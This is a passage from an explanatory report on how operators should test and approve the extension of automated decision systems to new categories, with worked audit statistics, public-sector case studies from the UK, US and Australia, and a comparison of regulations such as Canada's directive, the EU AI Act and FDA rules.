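A silent trial can expose faults in the surrounding software. Suppose the system flagged 2% of a random sample of stored medicine listings but flags 9% of live ones (invented figures). Forbidden medicines may have become more common, or the live site may send prices in cents while the training data had them in dollars. Staff can find out why before any seller loses a listing.

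The moderators' decisions are too unreliable to serve as the right answers, since they caught only 70% of forbidden supplements in the earlier invented comparison. Pharmacists should therefore label a random sample of the listings in the trial. If they labeled only the listings on which the system and the moderators disagree, they would have much less work but would miss every forbidden listing that both let through.

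### Limited release

After a silent trial, the marketplace still doesn't know how sellers will respond or how many will appeal. To find out, it can let the system decide on listings from a randomly chosen fifth of medicine sellers while moderators handle the rest. Dividing by seller is better than dividing by listing, since a seller whose listing is removed could post it again and land in the other group. Random selection makes the two groups comparable. If the marketplace picked sellers with clean records, or compared this month with last month, it couldn't separate the system's effect from differences between sellers or seasons.

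If the results are good, the marketplace can raise the share in steps, but it has to keep the process that produced those results. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, changed its process after a pilot. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* describes how HMRC compared Child Benefit claims with airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The pilot, in 2024, prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. For the first rollout, in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check against payroll records and sent most claimants longer, more complex letters.

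By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Over 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning in that rollout, equal to about a third of those suspensions. HMRC then brought the payroll check back. The pilot couldn't predict the rollout's error rate because HMRC had removed that check, which prevented many such errors. HMRC was matching data rather than using a classifier, but the lesson applies to classifiers too.

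### Auditing the cases that the system leaves alone

In the silent trial, moderators reviewed every listing. Once the system makes the decisions, nobody reviews the listings it approves, so the marketplace stops finding out whether those approvals were right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision on a case determines whether anyone learns the right answer.

Suppose the system decides 10,000 medicine listings in the first month of the limited release, removing 200 and leaving 9,800 up (all figures in this example are invented). Pharmacists check all the removals and find that 180 were forbidden, a precision of 90%. Precision would be the same whether the system had missed 20 forbidden listings or 2,000, but recall would be 90% in the first case and 8% in the second.

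To estimate the misses, pharmacists also have to check a random sample of the listings that stayed up.

| Invented figures | Listings | Audited | Forbidden in the audit | Estimated forbidden in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Left up | 9,800 | 1,000 | 20 | 196 |

If *F* is the number of flagged listings, *U* the number of unflagged ones, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each that the audit finds to be forbidden, then

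recall = *Fa* / (*Fa* + *Ub*).

Recall here is 180 / (180 + 196), or 48%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 misses found. The share of forbidden listings among those left up could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%, which gives a recall between 37% and 60%. That is still precise enough to reject the claim of 80%.

Confirming a high recall takes more work than rejecting one. If pharmacists audited 300 of the remaining listings and found nothing forbidden, up to 1% of the 9,800 could still be forbidden, which would mean 98 misses and a recall of 65%. The marketplace would need to audit about 650 listings without finding a miss to support a recall above 80%.

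It can use the pharmacists' time better by sampling some score ranges more heavily. Suppose 400 of the remaining listings scored between 0.4 and 0.8, just under the threshold, and 9,400 scored lower. Pharmacists audit half of the first group and find 50 forbidden listings, so each counts as two. They audit a tenth of the second group and find ten, so each counts as ten. The estimate is then 200 misses, close to the earlier one. This takes 140 more audits than before and makes the margin of error about a quarter smaller. The pharmacists can't skip the low scores, because a classifier can give a very low score to a forbidden listing of an unfamiliar kind.

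The same approach gives results by category. If antibiotics make up 2% of medicine listings, a random audit of 1,000 of those listings will include about 20 for antibiotics, too few to learn much from. The marketplace should draw a separate sample from each kind of medicine, report each result, and weight the results by the size of each category when it calculates the overall figure.

### Stopping rules

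HMRC began its rollout in August and problems emerged in mid-October, by which time thousands of families had lost payments. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had made no formal risk assessment of its decisions, and recommended that it be clear about how much risk it will accept. An agency can do this with a stopping rule, which sets, before the release begins, the numerical result that will pause the system and who has the authority to pause it. Without such a rule, staff who are keen to launch can explain away bad results each week.

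The rule for pausing the system has to allow for repeated checks. Under the marketplace's written claim, the system may remove at most 2% of lawful listings. Suppose one stage of the release lasts 12 weeks, and each week's audit contains 500 lawful listings (invented figures). A system exactly at the limit would wrongly remove ten of them in an average week, and 16 or more in about one week in 20. If staff paused the system whenever the weekly count reached 16, they would have a 44% chance of pausing it during the 12 weeks. Raising the trigger to 20 cuts that chance to about 4%. If the system removed 5% of lawful listings, the count would still reach 20 in at least one of the first two weeks about 98% of the time.

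When staff are waiting for permission to expand, checking repeatedly causes the opposite mistake of approving a system that makes too many errors. A system that wrongly removes 3% of lawful listings, which is over the limit, has about a 75% chance of producing at least one week with ten or fewer errors. The decision to expand should therefore be based on results from the whole planned period, not the first good week.

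Some events justify a pause without any statistics, such as a single approved listing for a counterfeit drug that could kill someone. The marketplace also has to keep enough moderators to take over on the day of a pause, because it can't follow its own rule if it has already dismissed them.

### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays monthly compensation to veterans whose illness or injury comes from military service. In December 2021 its benefits agency began to automate work on requests for a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. Software collected blood pressure readings and prescriptions from the department's medical records and put them on a summary sheet. A human rater then decided the claim and remained responsible for checking all the evidence. The software may not have contained a trained classifier.

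The agency chose hypertension because it had objective rating criteria, according to the VA inspector general's review, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). By January 2023 the agency had added 56 diagnostic codes, each for a medical condition, and expanded the work from one regional office to eight. Success with such a clear-cut condition would have been weak evidence that automation would work for the others.

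Even the evidence on hypertension was poor. The agency's reviewers had examined 167 of the first 183 claims (91%) and reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate. The inspector general checked some of the same sheets and found missing and incorrect readings, missing drugs, and no indication of whether a reading was taken at a stressful moment, such as an emergency room visit. A contractor later found faults on every sheet it examined, a finding the agency confirmed in January 2023. One of the project's leaders conceded that the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because they weren't experts in automation. The large sample didn't help because the reviewers couldn't recognise the errors.

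The inspector general also checked the raters' final decisions in 60 of the 183 claims, and 16 were wrong. The agency's ordinary quality checks had covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of decisions were wrong, three random checks would find no errors about 39% of the time. The agency's checks also weren't designed to produce results for each disability, so they couldn't have shown which of the new codes had high error rates.

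Officials also could not tell whether automation had sped up claims processing, because they had given the automated claims priority. A technology official acknowledged that this could become a problem when automation expanded. Claims with the same priority but no automation would have provided a fair comparison.

The 16 errors in 60 claims amount to 27%, and if the samples were random, the true share was plausibly between 17% and 39%. The inspector general blamed most of the errors on guidance to the raters that differed from the agency's manual, so 27% isn't the software's error rate. The samples also contained no claims under the 56 added codes, so they can't show whether the extension made decisions worse.

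The agency accepted two of the four recommendations fully, one in part and one in principle, and asked the VA inspector general to close all four. The inspector general refused, but acknowledged that the review had examined unfinished work at a single point in time. The inspector general did not close the recommendation on the accuracy of the summary sheets until December 2025, almost three years after the agency added the 56 codes.

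A second system at the same agency goes further and can grant a monthly benefit to a veteran's survivor without human involvement. The software, which the agency has phased in since May 2020, reads death certificates and claim forms and applies fixed rules. It sends the claims it can't grant to staff, so it can pay someone who isn't eligible but can't refuse anyone by itself.

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers an estimated 8,100 automated decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. At least 8,000 of the decisions or their notification letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, though the evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2% of decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total, in some cases because the system hadn't verified the claimant's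 eligibility. The error rate is about 99% or about 2%, depending on whether a correct payment with a defective explanation counts as an error. An operator should define what counts as an error when it writes its claim.

The agency's quality checks were again too weak. For automated claims, reviewers mostly checked whether the software had read the documents correctly and followed its rules. For claims that staff decided, they also checked whether the overall decision was appropriate. Checking a program against its own rules can't reveal a faulty rule, which repeats the same error in every claim it affects. The inspector general shared preliminary findings in March 2025. Two months later, the department announced improvements that would expand automation of these claims. The inspector general later reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

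The agency expressed "significant concerns" about the method and objected to the idea that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that the review made no such finding. The team had sampled more of those claims because early results suggested they carried a higher risk. The agency's quality staff had agreed with the errors the team identified. Sampling suspect cases more heavily is sound as long as the analysts weight the results, as in the pharmacists' audit.

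The agency also argued that the checklists for automated and human decisions needn't be identical. That is reasonable, and VA OIG had asked only for equal scrutiny. A third recommendation concerned a plan for Congress that hadn't fully explained the automation, and the agency answered that it had already consulted its lawyers. In July 2026, VA OIG closed the recommendations on scrutiny and the plan but left open the main one, which was to make the decisions comply with the law.

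The software in this case follows fixed rules, so the case can't show how a trained classifier handles an unfamiliar category. The drop from 27% to 2% also doesn't mean that the agency had improved, because the two reviews covered different benefits and counted different errors.

### Aged-care assessments in Australia

In Australia, assessors interview older people who want help at home and enter the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm uses the answers to assign each person one of eight funding levels. The levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year, and an error of one level can cost someone between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a commentary in Hindustan Times. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm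 as rules-based, so it too may not use a trained classifier.

The government launched the algorithm in November 2025. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from that May had allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. The government then removed this power, so the system decided cases on which it would only have advised under the earlier guidance.

The Australian Department of Health ran a live trial of the tool from April to July 2023, according to its *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial*. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department defended itself by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and over 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the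 algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Official information nonetheless gave the impression that they involved the current version, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian.

A trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and how long an interview takes, but not whether a later algorithm converts the answers into the right funding level. The 200,000 assessments are more relevant, but the department used them for tuning, so they aren't an independent test. This may explain how the department could cite thousands of trials even though a Senate hearing established, as Aged Care Guide reports, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout.

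The department could have run a silent trial of the final version. Assessors would have kept setting the funding levels while the algorithm calculated its own in the background, and clinicians would have examined a random sample of cases. Even under the older arrangement, the department had a simple way to look for warning signs, which was to count how often assessors adjusted the tool's results and for which kinds of patient. It could no longer do this once it took away the assessors' power to adjust them.

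The remaining evidence comes mostly from people who ask for a review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is little evidence of the algorithm's overall error rate, because people who received too much funding have no reason to ask for a review, unlike those who think they received too little.

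Comparing the funding levels with the care people turned out to need would give better evidence. According to the commentary in Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. The designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers called for, and experts can disagree. The department has defended standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently, but a fixed algorithm assigns the same level to the same answers every time even if that level is wrong.

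The Ombudsman's investigation doesn't show how often that happens. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that many outcomes were inappropriate, but EconoTimes notes that he neither checked the clinical accuracy of the funding levels nor measured how common wrong ones were. His findings concern how the department ran the system and described its evidence. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman considered it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. If they can, they could run the algorithm on past assessments and compare its levels with clinicians' judgements.

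### Benefit reviews in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has extended machine learning to new categories more gradually. Since 2021 it has used a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It then piloted the approach on claims involving people who live together, self-employed people and housing costs, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. Results on advances would have been weak evidence of how well the approach would work on these other claims.

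By November 2026 the department was testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to examine in its Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff decide what happens to each claim, but a claimant selected with the model's help still has to go through the review.

A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups such as age or disability. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be consistent with the test, since a review of a claim's accuracy isn't a fraud investigation. But the reply didn't include the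 referral or outcome rates, which an outsider would need to judge an extension.

The department says that Targeted Case Reviews have saved £1.7 billion. This shows that reviewing claims saves money, but to show that the model chooses claims well, the department has to compare the model's choices with random ones. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly pointed out that the review project was finding errors in 30% of cases, the same share as random sampling, and asked why it was worth the money. When those shares match, recall equals the false positive rate, so the selection method is no more likely to pick any given incorrect claim than any given correct one. The official in charge, Neil Couling, answered that AI could achieve a "higher hit rate" and said he was resisting pressure to go faster.

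The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, which has studied how claimants experience the reviews, says 21% of them find a payment error, according to IBTimes UK. Its project report, *Millions Reviewed*, appeared in September 2026 and is available from the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. The 21% and 30% figures don't show that the reviews now do worse than chance, because they come from different years and may count errors differently. The 21% also doesn't separate claims that the new model selected from the others.

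The researchers also warn that earlier tools at the department disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. If reviewers look only at selected claims, they will find more errors among whichever groups the model selects most, even if errors are equally common in every group. A later model trained on those results could learn to select the same groups. A random sample of claims from each group would show whether the model's choices reflect real differences in error rates.

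The department already has the start of such a sample. Couling told MPs in 2023 that it randomly samples about 3,000 Universal Credit cases. The department could run the new model on these claims without acting on its results, then count how many of the incorrect claims it would have selected. This would measure recall as well as precision, although the sample may include few claims from smaller categories such as the self-employed.

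The department's top official, Dame Sarah Healey, has said that it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected. That is a sensible intention, but a stopping rule would also need to state what result would trigger it. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential so that claimants can't learn how to avoid selection, but it could publish the error rates and a stopping rule without revealing those criteria. It hasn't released the test results, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the model works on any category of claim.

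## What current rules require when a system's scope changes

The veterans', aged-care and benefit agencies changed or widened their systems with little evidence about the new cases. Whether a rule would have stopped them depends on whether adding a category triggers a new assessment, whether that assessment must test the system on the new category, and who may read the result.

Several of the rules below require a document when a system's scope changes, but fewer require measured error rates for the new category. A department can describe an extension accurately on a form, list its risks and name a responsible official without knowing whether the system works on the new cases. Regulators revise these rules often, so this section gives the date of each version it describes.

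### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal government has the most explicit trigger. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a department uses software to make or support a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, says that about 97 federal institutions have to comply. The tax agency does not have to. Software that follows fixed rules and contains no trained classifier can still fall under the directive if it replaces or assists human judgement.

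The significant changes listed in the guide include changing the population of clients affected, using the system for a related or different service, and upgrading its analytical capabilities. Security patches, routine maintenance, a move to another host, and retraining that leaves the system's capabilities largely unchanged don't count. If a department that screened unemployment claims from employees also began screening claims from the self-employed, the population of clients would change, even if the code stayed the same.

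After a significant change, the department needs an updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible the effects of its decisions are. The level determines most of the department's other duties. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before the fourth review, which began in 2024.

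| Impact level | Outside experts who must review the system | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system | Nobody |
| II | At least one | The system | Nobody |
| III | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board |

An extension that moved a system from level II to level III would require a person to take over the final decisions. If the system stayed at level II, the department might have to do little more than update the questionnaire and publish it.

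The testing duty is less specific. Before launch, the department must have processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. It must also check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. The guide's instruction to verify that a modified system complies arguably means departments must run these tests again after an extension. But the directive doesn't require them to measure recall or the false positive rate on the new clients, and a system that performs equally badly for everyone could pass a bias test.

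The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the list of things to test. It also proposed that a senior official approve each updated assessment, that departments send the Secretariat, before launch, a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that they record each time staff override the system. These were proposals, so a department has to check the directive in force before relying on any of them.

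Canada has stronger publication rules. Amendments that took effect in April 2023 require departments to publish a system's assessment, and the outside review or a summary of it, before the system launches, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). Outsiders can therefore object before the system makes any decisions, if the published documents contain enough detail to support an objection.

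The directive also covers pilots whose output contributes to decisions about some real clients, but not tests whose results affect no real client's case. A silent trial is therefore probably exempt, so a department could use one to collect evidence about the new clients, then complete its assessment before a limited release.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Removing product listings isn't one of those purposes, so the marketplace could extend its classifier from furniture to medicines without any assessment under these duties, even if the classifier missed many counterfeit pills.

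Vetting individual sellers for loans would be different, because judging a person's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. (CERRE is a think tank. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported its series of papers on the Act, though it says they bear no responsibility for the contents.) These duties depend on how sensitive the new purpose is, so they may apply to a technically easy extension but not to a difficult one.

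A system that is already high-risk needs a new conformity assessment if the extension is a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a reprint of the Act's text, defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the changed system should count as a new one.

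CERRE illustrates the uncertainty of this test with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

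In a variant, the retailer changes nothing in the software but uses it for applicants to every job it advertises. This is almost a pure case of extending a system to new categories, and CERRE lists it among the ambiguous ones. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, which is a reason to count this as a change of purpose. A provider that assessed its software for shop assistants hasn't assessed it for accountants. But the listed purpose is "recruitment" in both cases, so a broader reading would find no change. The narrower reading is safer, because the marketplace's classifier had different recall for toys and supplements even though its purpose was the same.

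The words "foreseen or planned" also let a provider avoid a new assessment. If the provider had initially declared that its software ranks applicants for any job, adding accountants later would fall within the plan. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A broad declaration is reasonable if the provider has tested many kinds of job, including some that it left out of training. Without that evidence, the provider is giving itself the standing permission discussed at the start.

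A separate exemption covers systems that go on learning after launch. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation aren't substantial modifications. CERRE notes that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

A change to one system can also expose another to unfamiliar cases. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how easily its alarm goes off on the ward. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. Its provider had planned the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm program now receives risk scores based on a different population from the one used to validate it, and it may detect fewer emergencies. Because the alarm program itself hasn't been changed, nobody has an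 obvious reason to reassess it.

#### What the provider has to test

When the Act requires a new assessment, the provider needs performance evidence as well as documents. The system's accuracy must be appropriate to its intended purpose. The provider must define metrics and thresholds before testing and use data that reflect the setting where people will use the system. If the purpose now includes ranking accountants, a test on shop assistants alone would be hard to defend.

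The Act sets no minimum recall, however, and doesn't require separate results for each category. A provider could therefore report one accuracy figure for all jobs, even if the system did badly on accountants.

CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. The provider can sensibly avoid repeating the tests for shop assistants if the classifier is unchanged, but not if it has been retrained on accountants.

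#### Who checks the assessment

For most listed purposes, including employment, education and credit, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act calls this internal control, and it doesn't require an approved outside assessor, which the EU calls a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, however, need a notified body if the relevant technical standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other purposes.

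The company that sold the original system may know best where it fails. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, that company must help anyone who changes the system and so becomes its new provider. It must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reprints the official text. This could save the new provider from having to discover for itself a shortcut the system already relied on. The original company can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

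#### Dates, and systems already in use

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. No company can have broken the rule on substantial modification so far, so there is no enforcement record.

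Systems already in use on those dates come under the duties only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Read literally, "changes in their designs" would allow a company to apply an old, unaltered hiring tool to a new kind of job without ever coming under the Act. Recital 177 of the Act suggests otherwise, because it refers to changes in "design or intended purpose" and treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

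The timetable also gives companies a reason to rush. A company that extends its hiring tool in November 2027 needs no conformity assessment for the extension, but it might need one if it waits until January 2028 to collect better evidence.

Official guidance could settle some of these questions. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Guidelines on substantial modification were still being prepared in June, according to CERRE. CERRE recommends listing changes that do and don't count as substantial, in the style of existing guidance on medical software, and setting numerical thresholds where feasible. It also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers with heavy duties. That concern is fair for an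 employee who summarises CVs with a chatbot, but weaker for a company that deliberately applies a scoring system to a new group of people.

### Guidance for American banks

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than most, since a model built on one kind of loan may misjudge another. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even a sound model with accurate output can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. When a bank wants to use a model for something new, the guidance recommends "considering additional analysis" of that use and its limits, and reviewing existing controls.

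That passage describes exactly this kind of extension, but it only mentions "considering" more analysis. A bank that built a model on car loans and wants to use it for credit cards could do so and decide against the analysis. Under the guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the guidance doesn't specify whether using the model for credit cards would count as a first use. Its examples of testing include tests on unseen cases and on cases from a later period, but a bank could run both using only car loans.

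Under the guidance, a bank may also start using a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need. It should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. This resembles a limited release without the silent trial that should come first.

The result stays mostly inside the bank. Bank examiners may look at the analysis, but the guidance doesn't tell banks to publish it. The regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed. The veterans' benefits agency lacked at least the expertise when its reviewers passed faulty summary sheets as perfect.

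None of this is enforceable by itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, repeats that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. But regulators may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's text. They could therefore punish a bank that endangered itself by carelessly extending a model, but not one that merely skipped the recommended analysis.

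The guidance is also limited in scope. The regulators expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes software with fixed rules, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank extended its fraud checks by giving a language model a written rule for the new category, the guidance would probably not cover that check, and the bank would have to rely on its general risk controls. In April 2026 the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

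### Platforms, federal agencies and medical devices

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies more directly to the marketplace than the AI Act does. All but the smallest platforms must report on their content moderation at least once a year. Those that use automated moderation must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language.

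The Act doesn't require platforms to break down error rates by product category, so a failed extension can be hard to detect from the overall rate. Suppose the marketplace's classifier gets 1.5% of 950,000 familiar listings wrong and 8% of 50,000 medicine listings (invented figures). Its overall error rate is 1.8%. Readers of the report would see only a slight deterioration, up to a year after the marketplace began selling medicines. Only very large platforms must assess risks before they launch functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

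In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before deployment in a way that reflected expected real-world results, complete an impact assessment, and monitor for changes in the context of use. These duties applied to each use of AI, so an agency had to test a system on a new benefit if it regarded that benefit as a new use. If it regarded the benefit as part of an existing use, it might have relied on monitoring alone.

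The Food and Drug Administration has a firmer rule. Its device regulations require a manufacturer to file a new submission before making a major change to a device's intended use. If software detects one disease in scans, adding a second would usually count as a major change. The manufacturer then has to show FDA reviewers how the software performs on the second disease, and results for the first would not be enough.

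Manufacturers can also agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", for which the agency published final guidance on AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the changes, the tests for each one and the results that would count as acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The device must stay within its intended use, so a plan might cover retraining on scans from more hospitals but not adding an unrelated disease. This avoids the problem with the AI Act's "foreseen or planned" wording, because a manufacturer can't escape review of a new purpose by announcing it early.

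The rule applies to manufacturers, not doctors, who may generally use an authorised device for a purpose its maker never tested. A hospital that does so is itself extending the system, and the FDA may never see evidence of how well the device works for the new purpose.

### Driverless vehicles

Rules for driverless vehicles tie permission to a domain more clearly than any of these. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. To get a permit, the manufacturer has to say where and when the vehicle can drive itself, however well it drives in general.

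California's rules for the public deployment of autonomous vehicles, which took effect in 2018, required a manufacturer to name the vehicle's operational design domain, describe its testing there, and certify that the vehicle could not drive itself anywhere else. Widening the domain required approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles. In 2023, the department allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a system that drives on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain.

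The technical limit matters as much as the permit. A car can turn off self-driving when it detects heavy rain, but a classifier scores a medicine listing just as it would a listing for a chair. The marketplace could impose a similar limit based on each listing's declared category, but this would be easier to evade because a seller can list antibiotics under "supplements".

The permit doesn't guarantee that the evidence behind it is good. California relied heavily on manufacturers' own tests and certifications, and a domain defined by roads and weather can still contain situations that nobody tested. The department could withdraw permission, and in October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department said that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.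 It did not accuse Cruise of driving outside its approved domain, so the case shows how strong the sanction is but not how well the domain limits work.

### The rules compared

Canada's directive mainly requires paperwork, although it is the clearest about what counts as a change of scope. The FDA and California's vehicle regulator require performance evidence for the new use or domain, and an official outside the company must accept it. The AI Act will require such evidence too, but in most cases only the provider will assess it. The entries below describe the versions dated in the first column. Those for platforms, federal agencies, medical devices and vehicles are older, so operators should check for later amendments.

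| Rule and version | Does a new category trigger a new assessment? | Must a test cover the new category? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (text from before the fourth review, guide of June 2025) | Yes, if the service or the affected population changes | Bias tests, but no error rates for the new category | The public sees the assessment, plus the outside review from level II |
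| EU AI Act (as amended in July 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027) | Only for high-risk systems, if the change is unplanned and alters the purpose or affects compliance | Yes in principle, with no minimum score | Usually the provider alone, unless an authority asks |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | No, except for critical new functions on very large platforms | No, an overall error rate is enough | The public, after the event |
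| US federal agency memorandum (April 2025) | Yes, if the agency treats the category as a new high-impact use | Yes, on the same condition | Mainly agency officials |
| US medical device rules (with guidance of December 2024) | Yes, for a major change in intended use | Yes | FDA reviewers |
| US bank guidance (April 2026) | No, banks should only consider more analysis | No | The bank, and possibly its examiners |
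| California's driverless vehicle rules (2018) | Yes, for a wider operational design domain | Yes, through the manufacturer's own tests | The Department of Motor Vehicles |

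## The evidence to require before approving an extension

Few current rules require measured error rates for a new category, so whoever approves an extension usually has to ask for them. The approver could be a manager at the marketplace, a hospital committee or a regulator. The operator should supply a file with seven items.

| Item | What it should contain | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
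| Written claim | The decision, the cases it covers, and a limit for each kind of error | Choosing the limits after seeing the scores |
| Category map | How the target category differs from the source categories in inputs, rule, people and share of violations | Treating a new problem as a familiar one |
| Held-out results | Recall and false positive rate for every source category, with the prediction interval | Hiding a failed category in an average |
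| Direct test | Results on labelled cases from the target category, wherever the operator can get labels | Assuming that old scores carry over |
| Comparison | The present process's results on the same cases | Replacing a process with a worse one |
| Trial plan | The stages of a live trial and the result that stops it | Relying on stored cases alone |
| Withdrawal conditions | The events and dates that end the approval | Keeping a permission after its evidence is out of date |

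The written claim should cover everything the operator will do with a flag. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions justify every claim that affects people, including claims that appear only in an interface or in staff practice. Suppose the marketplace's classifier detects medicine listings from sellers without a pharmacy licence, but the notice to the seller says "counterfeit", and three notices lead to a ban. The marketplace is claiming that the seller has no licence, the product is fake and the seller is dishonest. A recall of 90% on the licence rule is evidence only for the first claim.

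The category map matters most when an operator extends a system in small steps. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of such devices, many of which lack rigorous clinical validation. The marketplace could similarly extend its system from vitamins to herbal sleep aids, then to melatonin, and finally to prescription sleeping pills. Each step looks minor, but the last product is very different from the first. The map should therefore compare the new category with those on which someone has tested the system, not with the most recently approved one.

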